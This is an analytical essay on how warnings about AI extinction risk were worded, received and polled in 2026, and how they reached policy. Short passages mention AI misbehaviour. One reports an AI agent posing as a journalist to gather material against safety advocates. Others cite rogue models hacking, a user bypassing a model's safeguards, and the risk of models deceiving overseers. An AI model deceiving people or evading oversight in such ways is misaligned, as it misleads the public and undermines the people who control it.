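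Another commenter pointed out that candid people won't all say the same thing. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 25% may fear that a badly designed halt would make things worse, and so can't honestly say "this is ridiculous and should stop" without explaining what kind of halt they want. Soares's examples in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* allow for this. He approves of a developer who is building the technology but says that all AI companies should ideally shut down, provided the developer means it. He disapproves of someone who fears superintelligence but talks only about terrorists making bioweapons.

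In 2026 Rob Bensinger, who works in communications at MIRI, accused Anthropic and people around Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, of playing down the danger to sound reassuring. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that these people had said alarming things in public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for example, had given a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". Alexander argued that they stopped short of calling the situation hopeless because they didn't think it was.

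Bensinger answered that speakers should be judged by their average statement, weighted by how visible they try to make each one, and that a few alarming quotations are not enough. Amodei gave the 25% figure when an interviewer asked for it on stage, while Anthropic has never put a plain warning at the top of its website. Bensinger also quoted Amodei telling lawmakers that long-term risks were "abstract and distant", and that it might be best to approach them "indirectly by addressing more imminent risks". Here the head of an AI company was arguing for leading with nearer harms. Bensinger objected that "distant" gave lawmakers the wrong idea, because Amodei expects very powerful AI within years.

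That objection is hard to answer if Amodei believed the danger was close. A speaker can choose which risk to discuss first, but describing a near danger as remote misstates the facts. The comparison with Anthropic's website is weaker, since companies rarely advertise the dangers of their products. Bensinger would reply that few other products might kill everyone. Amodei has since signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a much more prominent warning.

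Alexander was also defending message discipline, which means choosing words for their effect on an audience. He said that readers often told him his writing had made them take AI risk seriously after MIRI had put them off. This is the same kind of evidence as Soares's dinner, but it supports the opposite conclusion. Both men hear mostly from people who liked their approach and little from those who stopped reading.

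The exchange also showed that someone can be candid about his own opinion and still describe other people's inaccurately. Bensinger had summarised his opponents' views in words designed to expose their flaws, and the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris objected that his opponents did not hold those views. Bensinger then apologised for phrasing that was "needlessly confusing and sloppy" and for seeming to criticise Open Philanthropy's staff in general.

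Many people who fear extinction also care about unemployment and children's safety, and they can honestly start with those concerns, as the script in the dial tests did before it went on to catastrophe. This is misleading if the speaker doesn't care about the harm they start with, or hides their reason for wanting a law from people who would oppose it if they knew. A campaigner could avoid both problems by telling a town meeting, "I'm worried about your jobs, and I'm even more worried that we'll lose control of these systems. The law I want would deal with the second problem and do little about the first."

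## What happened to public opinion after the warnings of September 2026?

In September 2026 several people who build AI systems said plainly that the technology could kill everyone, and within a week pollsters were asking Americans about it. Most were worried, but a majority had already been worried a year earlier, and the polls offer little evidence that the warnings changed many minds. There is better evidence that opinion had been changing gradually. AI was becoming more important to voters well before September, and although liberals and conservatives feared extinction about equally in 2023, that fear had since become more common among liberals.

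### Coxon's thread and the replies

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, 27, had worked for about three years on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from vast amounts of text. He had spent most of that time at OpenAI and no more than a few months at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives".

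In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) quotes other parts of the thread. Coxon said that executives chose sensible-sounding words for the press but expressed fear in private, which is close to Bensinger's complaint about Anthropic. Coxon also said that the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable.

*An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that the first post had 104 million views by the next day and 169 million by 13 September. Jan Leike's 2024 post about resigning from OpenAI over safety reached 6 million. A view means only that a post appeared on a screen, so these figures measure how much attention the posts got but don't show whether they persuaded anyone.

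Evan Hubinger endorsed the thread on 9 September and estimated a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan that was "clearly on track". Two other Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But he wanted something milder than Coxon did, and wrote that pacing did not mean halting the training of models.

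Coxon's tone was grave and accusing, but he insulted nobody. He credited Anthropic with a respectable motive, the belief that no one else would act responsibly. Hubinger sounded almost cheerful and put an exclamation mark after "kill all humans". Amodei was measured and framed the danger differently, warning in his essay that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

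*The Wall Street Journal* ran an exclusive 18 minutes before the thread appeared. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) lists some of the coverage that followed. *Vox* ran the headline "The week the AI freakout went mainstream". Coxon told the BBC that people building the technology were "genuinely frightened" and that some had looked at rural property. *The Guardian* assessed the warnings on 9 September and quoted sceptics such as Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who called Terminator scenarios a distraction from real issues. Many people therefore saw the warning alongside a rebuttal, unlike the participants who read frightening articles in experiments.

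Commentators disagree about why this resignation spread when earlier ones had not. The blogger paddo credits the replies, because employers had stayed silent after earlier warnings and this time senior people agreed. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, credits timing, because OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, and the hacking of Hugging Face had already made outsiders think they should pay attention to AI. Lambert also mentions the coordination with the press and the fact that "fear sells", which is the only one of these explanations that has much to do with tone.

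### How commentators received the warnings

Some critics rejected Coxon's warning but defended his character. Marcus called the extinction scenario a fantasy but objected to attempts, apparently from the political right, to "assassinate Coxon's character". Lambert thinks that complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, but considers Coxon sincere and thinks disasters such as cyberattacks on vital infrastructure deserve debate.

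Others were scornful. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called the claim "absolutely preposterous" and wrote that Coxon was "huffing the fumes" from that factory. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, explained his indifference to the warnings by saying that "some people are just crazy". So Coxon's civil thread got an uncivil reception, which fits the finding that half of non-toxic Reddit posts attract at least one toxic comment.

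Sharp also made an argument that did not depend on the insult. He noted that in 2019, Amodei and others at OpenAI thought GPT-2, a language model that now looks harmless, was too dangerous to release. A record of false alarms is a fair reason to discount the next alarm, but it is weak evidence about the danger of systems that can do far more than GPT-2.

Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, saw the thread as a familiar way for the industry to build market hype. She also said such claims terrorise the public, and reported getting many messages from anxious people after she shared a sceptical post about the thread. Their fear was no doubt real, but the messages don't show how common it was, because people who weren't worried had no reason to write to her.

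### What Americans told pollsters

*Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) describes the first poll, Politico's, in which the firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Asked about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 17% called it "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% moderate, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. On the pace of development, 48% said that AI was "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue for its benefits.

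CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow development but not stop it.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on 30 September. In it, 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Its other main results were:

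- **Pace:** 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.
- **Trust:** 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 24% had some or a lot.
- **Source of harm:** 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so.
- **Rules:** 86% would require AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down.

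Support for halting AI depends on which other options a poll offers. When Politico asked people to choose between pausing and carrying on, almost half chose pausing. When the Quinnipiac University Poll also offered slowing down, more people chose that than stopping.

After three weeks of news about AI that might escape human control, more people still chose human misuse over loss of control as the main source of harm, which is awkward for Coxon and Hubinger. But people who chose misuse may fear both, and may find criminals easier to picture.

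On 16 September, Gold (2026) reported in *The public wants a say in AI development* that half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. In an October AP-NORC poll, reported by Ortutay and Sanders, 64% of adults said it was developing too fast. The 14-point difference does not necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind, because the first poll covered only voters and the two polls were run by different pollsters.

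### Did the warnings change minds?

SmarterArticles writes that "the belief rose on cue" after the warnings. As evidence, it compares Politico's poll with one YouGov conducted for Yahoo News in October 2025, in which 53% of 1,770 adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. By that comparison, belief seems to have risen by ten points in 11 months.

The rise becomes a fall if the questions are compared differently. A person who sees a "moderate" risk may not think the disaster is likely. If only "significant" and "almost certain" count as likely, the September figure is 37%, a fall of 16 points. The table shows how much such figures vary with the question asked.

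| Poll of Americans | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News/YouGov, October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 (registered voters) | Whether AI is likely to drive humanity extinct | 27% likely |
| Politico, September 2026 | How great the risk is that AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | How concerned people are that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% somewhat or very concerned |

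Fear of extinction surely did not halve over the winter and then more than double by September. "Concerned" is also an easier standard to meet than "likely", because people can be concerned about something they consider improbable.

Poll respondents also sometimes answer "likely" without having thought carefully about the odds. In an earlier YouGov poll, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, while 70% said the same of nuclear weapons and 25% of an alien invasion.

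The Quinnipiac University Poll allows a fair comparison because it asked the same question before the warnings, in March 2026, and after them, in September. It asked whether AI would do more good or harm in people's day-to-day lives. In September, 53% expected more harm and 34% more good, which the pollsters described as little changed. This counts against a large shift in the general view of AI. It is weaker evidence about views on extinction, since someone who now fears a future catastrophe may still find chatbots useful in daily life.

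Earlier polls support the same conclusion. If the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction in May 2023 raised public concern, the rise did not last. In April 2023, the month before the statement, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov repeated the question to 1,989 adults in November, the figure was 43%. By late 2024, it was 36% in a survey that MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* describes in nearly the same words.

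There are signs that concern about AI rose in 2026. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll from 18 to 21 September, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports growing worry in Britain in the week of the warnings. But according to SmarterArticles, the share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center they were more concerned than excited about AI had already risen from 37% in 2021 to 52% by mid-2026. A further rise in September might therefore have happened without Coxon.

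The polls could also have missed a real effect. As a hypothetical example, if 30 million American adults read the thread and it persuaded one in ten of them that extinction was likely, that would be three million people, but only about 1% of American adults. Polls of 2,000 people cannot reliably detect a change that small. The evidence is therefore against a large change in belief, but it cannot settle whether there was a small one.

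### Belief and salience

An issue can become much more important to voters while their beliefs about it stay the same. People asked how likely AI is to destroy humanity give whatever opinion they have, even if they had not thought about it for months. But when a pollster asks for the most important issues facing the country, people tend to name what is already on their minds, and AI has to compete with prices, health care and war.

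In a hypothetical group of 1,000 voters, 530 think AI is likely to destroy humanity and 60 name AI among their top two issues. After a month of headlines, 150 might name it, with all the new ones coming from the 530. Salience would have more than doubled without anyone changing their estimate of the danger. There was plenty of room for this in 2026, because few of the voters who expected extinction in The Argument's poll made AI a priority. Salience can also fall just as quickly when another story takes over.

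The best evidence that AI's salience rose comes from Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm. In January 2026 AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, but it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that, in the firm's polling, AI mattered more to voters than guns, climate change or abortion. These results can both be right, because ten issues ranked below AI.

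Blue Rose's January ranking came more than seven months before Coxon resigned, so it cannot measure the effect of the warnings. It shows that the warnings reached voters who were already paying more attention to AI, which supports Lambert's explanation of why the thread spread.

The risk of extinction may not have drawn that attention, either. Cupp's *Trump on wrong side of AI issue* describes AI as a new issue taking up an outsized part of the autumn campaign, but puts opposition to data centres first among the reasons. It cites a poll in which 65% of Americans did not want one in their community. Voters who name "AI" as a top issue may be thinking of a data centre being built nearby.

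SmarterArticles argues that the warnings did not change what people did, but some of its evidence is poor. It notes that Gallup's March 2026 survey of national worries did not include AI among its 16 categories, so respondents could not choose it. It also cites the small turnout of about 300 at a London march that PauseAI called the largest AI safety protest ever held. That march took place in February, so it could hardly show how people responded to warnings in September.

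After the midterm elections, Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026) reported that voters in a survey of 3,000 preferred the progressive position on AI to the conservative one by a double-digit margin. Navigator is a progressive polling project, and its wording may have widened the margin. Voters can also prefer one side's position on AI without voting because of it.

### Liberals became more worried and conservatives did not

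Liberals and conservatives have moved apart on extinction. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2023 with 2026.

| Concerned about AI causing the end of humanity | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

Conservatives were slightly more concerned than liberals in 2023, but in 2026 liberals were more concerned by 17 points. This comparison doesn't show that the change happened in September, because liberals could have become worried at any point between the two years, perhaps months before Coxon's thread.

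Other research suggests that the divide is either recent or specific to certain questions. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that runs psychology studies, found no statistically significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI. Its data are from October 2025, according to the longer report by Travis M. But the study combined 16 worries, so the average could have hidden a divide over extinction.

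In September 2026 Republicans were less worried about AI than Democrats, but the size of the gap depended on the question. The YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. In Politico's poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters. *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, found that 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation.

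Liberals became more worried about AI, while conservatives did not. If new evidence about AI had persuaded everyone who saw it, conservatives should have become more worried too. The spread of chatbots doesn't explain the difference by itself either. Frequent users of AI tools were more worried about extinction in YouGov's earlier poll, but conservatives also use chatbots. Something must have affected only liberals, or cancelled the effect among conservatives.

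Politicians may well have helped change public opinion, since people often take their view of an unfamiliar subject from politicians they trust. By late September, Trump was calling fears of extinction a hoax, and *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) describes Democrats turning anxiety about AI into a theme for the next presidential race. But politicians also follow their voters, so the Democrats may have been responding to a change that had already happened.

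In September, polls still disagreed about which party had the advantage on AI. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported on 15 September that a *New York Times*/Siena poll found voters trusted Republicans slightly more on the issue. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant advantage.

Liberals may also fear AI partly because they distrust whoever is in charge of it. In *Trump and AI*, 86% of Democrats disapproved of Trump's handling of AI policy. Among Republicans, 40% approved, 18% disapproved and 42% were unsure. People have more reason to fear a dangerous technology if they think the government will not control it. Because so many Republicans are unsure, the gap could still widen or close.

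Who gives the warnings may also matter. Few Americans trust the leaders of AI companies, but in Politico's poll about half said that leaders who warn AI could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while only 26% called the warnings marketing. People may distrust an executive's promises and still believe him when he says his own product is dangerous.

Coxon was harder to accuse of selling something than the executives were, because he had given up his job and, according to paddo, left before receiving his first shares. But he came from the same world, whose leaders Sharp dismisses as "jittery and off-putting and profoundly secular", with little experience of life outside San Francisco. Readers who share that reaction may reject any warning from an AI company, whether it comes from the chief executive or someone who has just quit. If conservatives react this way more often than liberals do, the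 messengers could have widened the divide. In the dial tests earlier that summer, warnings from AI executives persuaded few conservatives, which is consistent with this explanation, but the tests did not include anyone like Coxon.

### Why polls cannot isolate tone

Even a clear jump in concern between August and October would not show whether Coxon's tone had helped, because his accusation, Hubinger's number and Amodei's measured essay all reached the public within five days. They differed in tone, but also in who was speaking, what he claimed and what he wanted done. People were also hearing about the Hugging Face attack, data centres and Trump's dismissals.

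Asking people whether they had seen the thread would help only a little, because people who follow AI news were more likely to see it and may already have been more worried. Many others knew of the thread only from a headline or a television interview, which repeated the claim that AI might kill everyone, but in a journalist's tone rather than Coxon's.

Pollsters could have seen who changed their minds by questioning the same people in August and again in late September. To separate the effect of tone from that of the messenger, researchers would have to assign both at random. They could give participants Coxon's main claim in either his accusing words or calmer ones, and attribute each version to either a departing employee or a serving chief executive. If the accusing version persuaded people only when it was attributed to the employee, that would suggest that the effect of an accusing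 tone depends on who uses it.

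## How does the language of the debate reach policy?

Language about AI risk can affect policy in several ways. It can worry enough voters that legislators respond. Party leaders can tell their supporters what to think about the risk. Opponents can discredit a proposal by labeling the people behind it, and insiders can make their case to officials in private. People tried all of these in 2026, but the year's strongest federal measures followed discoveries about what particular models could do. The administration that imposed those measures later called fears of an AI takeover a hoax.

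### Public attention and Congress

The September warnings seem to have quickly raised AI's salience. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) cites polling by Blue Rose Research which suggests that it rose more in one week than in the previous year. Some politicians responded within days. The Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were rules to prevent grave harm, including compulsory safeguards and testing (quoted in Common Dreams, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, 2026).

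Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September, when they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the magazine *Reason*, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Sanders told the Senate in December that AI was a "national emergency". The bill has not become law. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

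The warnings may help explain that bill's timing, but Congress was already interested in advanced AI. Before the August recess ended, the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* discussed two other new bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, and cited recent hacking by rogue models as a reason to legislate. In mid-September, the AFP report in RTL Today's *I am the hoax buster* (2026) still described Congress as apparently deadlocked.

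Congress had been more decisive in 2025, when Republican leaders tried to ban states from regulating AI. That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill, after the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn and others objected that it would leave children and artists unprotected. By December, according to Axios' *Trump bets party, presidency on AI* (2025), Congress had rejected the idea twice. The Senate vote fits the finding that voters respond more to messages about children than about extinction, although senators also had a general reason to defend their states' powers.

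Opponents of regulation can also make AI a more prominent issue, sometimes by accident. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that it launched with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had written the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety standards. Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* called the attack "a nice boost" for a candidate who had been well behind the front-runners.

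Bores still lost the primary in June. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an analysis by The Intercept, reports that Leading the Future and its main rival, Public First, spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". That may be true, but he had a reason to look for something good in his defeat.

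His defeat also doesn't show that voters rejected AI regulation, because AI super PACs often campaign on other things. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video ad campaigns. One praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", while another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". The groups behind such ads can gain allies in Congress without changing voters' views on AI.

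### Trump's "hoax" posts

On 14 September, two days after Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, Donald Trump replied on Truth Social. In posts quoted by ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he wrote that the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX". He said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also attacked people's motives, calling opponents of the technology "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" and accusing Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'", according to RTL Today.

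Trump did give reasons, saying that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centres, and asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Forlini (2026) adds in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the administration feared a slowdown would hurt the stock market.

The word "hoax" also signals to supporters which side to take. Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) points out that Trump put fear of AI in the same category as the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments. Supporters who already have a view on those can infer the view of AI expected of them. Trump had used a similar tone about local opposition before the warnings. At the end of August, he wrote that a community could have no reason to refuse a data centre other than wanting to stay "backwards and poor",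 according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump mocks data center opponents as wanting to stay 'backwards and poor'* (2026). A week after the "hoax" posts, he again dismissed the warnings and promised to speed up work on "super intelligence", according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026).

It is hard to tell whether Trump's supporters followed him. Forlini suggests that the attacks may have backfired, because anti-AI feeling seems to have grown since they began, and cites Politico's September poll. But that poll closed the day after Trump's posts, so it can't show whether they backfired or worked.

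Axios described Trump's views on AI in 2025 as de facto Republican orthodoxy, but noted that his former strategist Steve Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley were warning about the technology. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed a letter asking him to examine and approve the most powerful new models before release. The letter came from Humans First, a group that campaigns for AI safety among conservatives.

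### SB 1047 and its backers

A label can affect policy without changing anyone's estimate of the danger from AI. Legislators who come to see a bill's supporters as cranks or profiteers may not want to be associated with it. Both sides tried something like this in 2024 over SB 1047, the California bill that Nate Soares later called too timid.

State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and submit to audits, and it would have allowed the state to sue them over catastrophic harm. AI researcher Andrew Ng told the *Financial Times* that the bill created "massive liabilities for science-fiction risks". Yann LeCun blamed the bill on an illusion of existential risk spread by "delusional think-tanks".

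Others attacked the motives of Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety was linked to one of the bill's sponsors. Hendrycks had helped found a company that tests AI systems for safety. Opponents said the company stood to profit from the law, and he gave up his stake.

Supporters attacked their opponents' honesty in turn. Wiener accused Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator of spreading falsehoods, including a claim that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse of their models. The claim was misleading, but it was based on an early version of the bill that would have made it perjury to lie in a safety certification.

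The bill passed both houses, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. His veto message contained none of these insults. He called the bill "well-intentioned" and agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that it singled out models by cost and size, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to even basic functions, regardless of whether a system was used in a risky setting. He thought the bill could give the public "a false sense of security".

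A year later Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It still singles out models by the amount of computing used to train them, so Newsom's objection to that approach cannot have been decisive in 2024. SB 53's lighter requirements probably mattered more. It dropped the earlier bill's rules on shutdown and on liability for catastrophes, and followed advice from experts Newsom convened after the veto.

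A less demanding bill from the same senator, with many of the same supporters, became law, which suggests that the content of SB 1047 mattered more than the names people called its backers. This also gives some support to Soares's friend, who thought a milder bill might have passed. In December 2025, New York Governor Kathy Hochul similarly signed the RAISE Act after negotiating it closer to California's law. The labels may still have had an effect that the veto message wouldn't show. Ridicule may have helped stir up hostility among investors and researchers, which Newsom could have counted as a reason not to sign.

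### The campaign of September 2026

By 2026 the favourite target was effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. Many of its followers work on AI safety. Forlini reports that a Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called the movement's ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian". Gold (2026) writes in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration casts effective altruists as the enemy.

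Tyler Johnston tried to find out who was behind the wider wave of attacks. Using AI tools and keyword searches on Twitter (now X), Johnston collected more than 10,000 tweets and identified dozens of accounts promoting the narrative. Johnston then sorted the tweets into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, a group that tests what AI models can do, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. The last is an ordinary policy argument that someone could make without disparaging anybody.

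Versions of these arguments had long circulated, but Johnston found that each spiked immediately after Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September. Much of the activity came from accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry or political operatives working for the industry. These included accounts of people linked to Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz and *All-In*, a podcast co-hosted by Trump's adviser David Sacks. Johnston concluded that the industry's allies were running the kind of messaging campaign they accused safety advocates of running.

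The analysis is better evidence of who took part than of coordination. Coxon's thread drew so much attention that its opponents would have had plenty to say that week even without speaking to each other. People who share an employer or investors also tend to share opinions, without being told what to post. To show coordination, Johnston would need to find instructions, payments or near-identical wording.

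Johnston searched for particular attacks and then studied the accounts that made them, so the sample can't show what share of all criticism came from the industry. Johnston acknowledges that heavy posters with no known industry ties also took part. They included Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger", and some people on the left who think safety fears are industry hype. A similar search for posts that praised Coxon might have found a network of safety organisations and their funders.

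Johnston runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns against AI companies' conduct, so he is not neutral either. He concedes that many well-funded groups are promoting concern about AI risk and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism.

The evidence that pro-AI groups have bought influence online is more direct, though it concerns a different message. Obsolete quotes the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who found marketing agencies offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from China. The client was Build American AI, a sister organisation of Leading the Future. In January 2026, *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) had also described suspiciously similar posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against a bill to keep advanced AI chips from China. Similar wording is a better sign of coordination than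 similar timing, but people also copy each other without being paid.

PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* describes an email from a "Michael Chen" asking for comment for an article on "anti-AI radicalism". An investigation by Model Republic, which also publishes Johnston's work, identified Chen as an AI agent and said the ownership of his news site appeared to lead back to OpenAI. PauseAI and Model Republic both oppose the companies they are writing about, and Model Republic's wording leaves the link to OpenAI uncertain.

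### The critics' case

Critics make much the same accusation against the people giving the warnings. Andrew Ng accepts that AI has harmful uses, but in his letter *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025) he argues that talk of extinction benefits those who spread it. He says companies training large models have used it to push governments into burdening their competitors, including people who release models openly. Like Gary Marcus, Ng thinks it also attracts investors, and he says it lets companies and legislators present themselves as saviours.

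In *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped* (2026), the conservative columnist David Strom argues that the warnings about AI are mainly an attempt to form a cartel. He says OpenAI and Anthropic face financial ruin and want regulation that would make them "too big to fail", and that Democrats would in return get to decide what AI presents as reality. He thinks a frightening, cinematic danger makes people easier to manipulate. Yet he shares many fears with the people he calls "a bunch of crazies", including cyberattacks, weapons development, fraud and mass layoffs.

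A third accusation is that a rich network has manufactured the alarm. Basu reports that Sacks calls this network a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and that he and his co-hosts suggested the September outcry was a "psyop" timed for the election. Fortune (2025) traces most of the money Sacks has in mind to effective altruists. Some of Trump's allies also suspect that Humans First is "astroturf", a campaign that looks grassroots but has hidden backers, because effective altruists helped start it.

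These critics are right that safety groups have rich donors and that companies can gain from regulation. Coxon's announcement was coordinated with the press, but people also plan publicity for things they sincerely believe. Knowing who paid for a claim is a good reason to check it, but doesn't settle whether it is true.

Another problem with the cartel theory is that AI companies have often opposed the rules they supposedly want. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic gave it only cautious support after amendments. OpenAI's Brockman helped to fund Leading the Future, which was set up to discourage regulation. Trump's complaint also conflicts with Strom's, since Trump thinks regulation would bankrupt AI companies and Strom thinks it would save them from bankruptcy.

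Some of the people who ridicule AI safety researchers support regulating AI. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, compares the researchers to people paid vast sums to worry about superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones into humans. Greenwood argues that governments made drones safer through a slow, boring process run by aviation experts, and should take the same approach to AI. A legislator persuaded by the comparison might therefore reject a bill on superintelligence and vote for a stricter one on ordinary product safety.

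### The June order and private access

Some safety advocates have never relied much on public opinion. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits an "inside game" with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and with Britain's AI Security Institute, which hired experts from leading laboratories to test models. Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that this approach suits AI because the most useful policies keep changing with the technology, and a mass movement can't easily change its demands to match. But officials can undo what insiders achieve, as Trump did when he repealed Biden's order soon after returning to office.

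Opponents of regulation also have access to policymakers. Trump was due to sign an order on advanced AI on 21 May 2026 but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026). He signed a narrower version on 2 June. The new text explicitly states that it should not be read as a licensing requirement (The Washington Times, 2026).

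If the reports are right, a few phone calls did more to change federal policy in 12 days than months of public argument did. The calls may have worked because the callers had better arguments, or because Trump cared more about keeping them happy.

The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The head of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, based on their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Trump cited national security, American leadership in AI and a refusal to stifle innovation through "overly burdensome regulation". The order did not mention extinction or loss of control.

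Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking explains the order better than any change in language does. The Center for American Progress describes the announcement as the trigger, and the order's focus on cyberattacks fits that account.

The government's next actions fit the text of the order much less well. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and another model, Fable, from public use. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the decision apparently followed a report from Amazon that someone had bypassed a model's safeguards. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group, and it waited until July for approval to release the model widely.

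The Center for American Progress calls this licensing in all but name. It is a liberal think tank and critic of the administration, but the sequence of events supports its description. The dispute over the word "licensing" seems to have changed the text of the order but done little to restrain officials. It may also have made the system harder to scrutinise, since the government finished the details of its "voluntary" framework in August without publishing them. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), they were still secret in mid-October.

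The motive for the June ban is also disputed. The reported safety problem is one explanation, but the administration had been fighting Anthropic in court, and Transformer could not tell whether officials wanted to protect the public or punish a company they disliked. Trump later defended himself in the same posts in which he called the danger a hoax, saying his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things.

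So the administration restricted powerful models as a hacking threat while mocking the idea that they might escape human control. This offers safety researchers some reassurance, because officials who reject their language may still test the models that worry researchers. But a test of hacking ability could miss a model that deceives its overseers.

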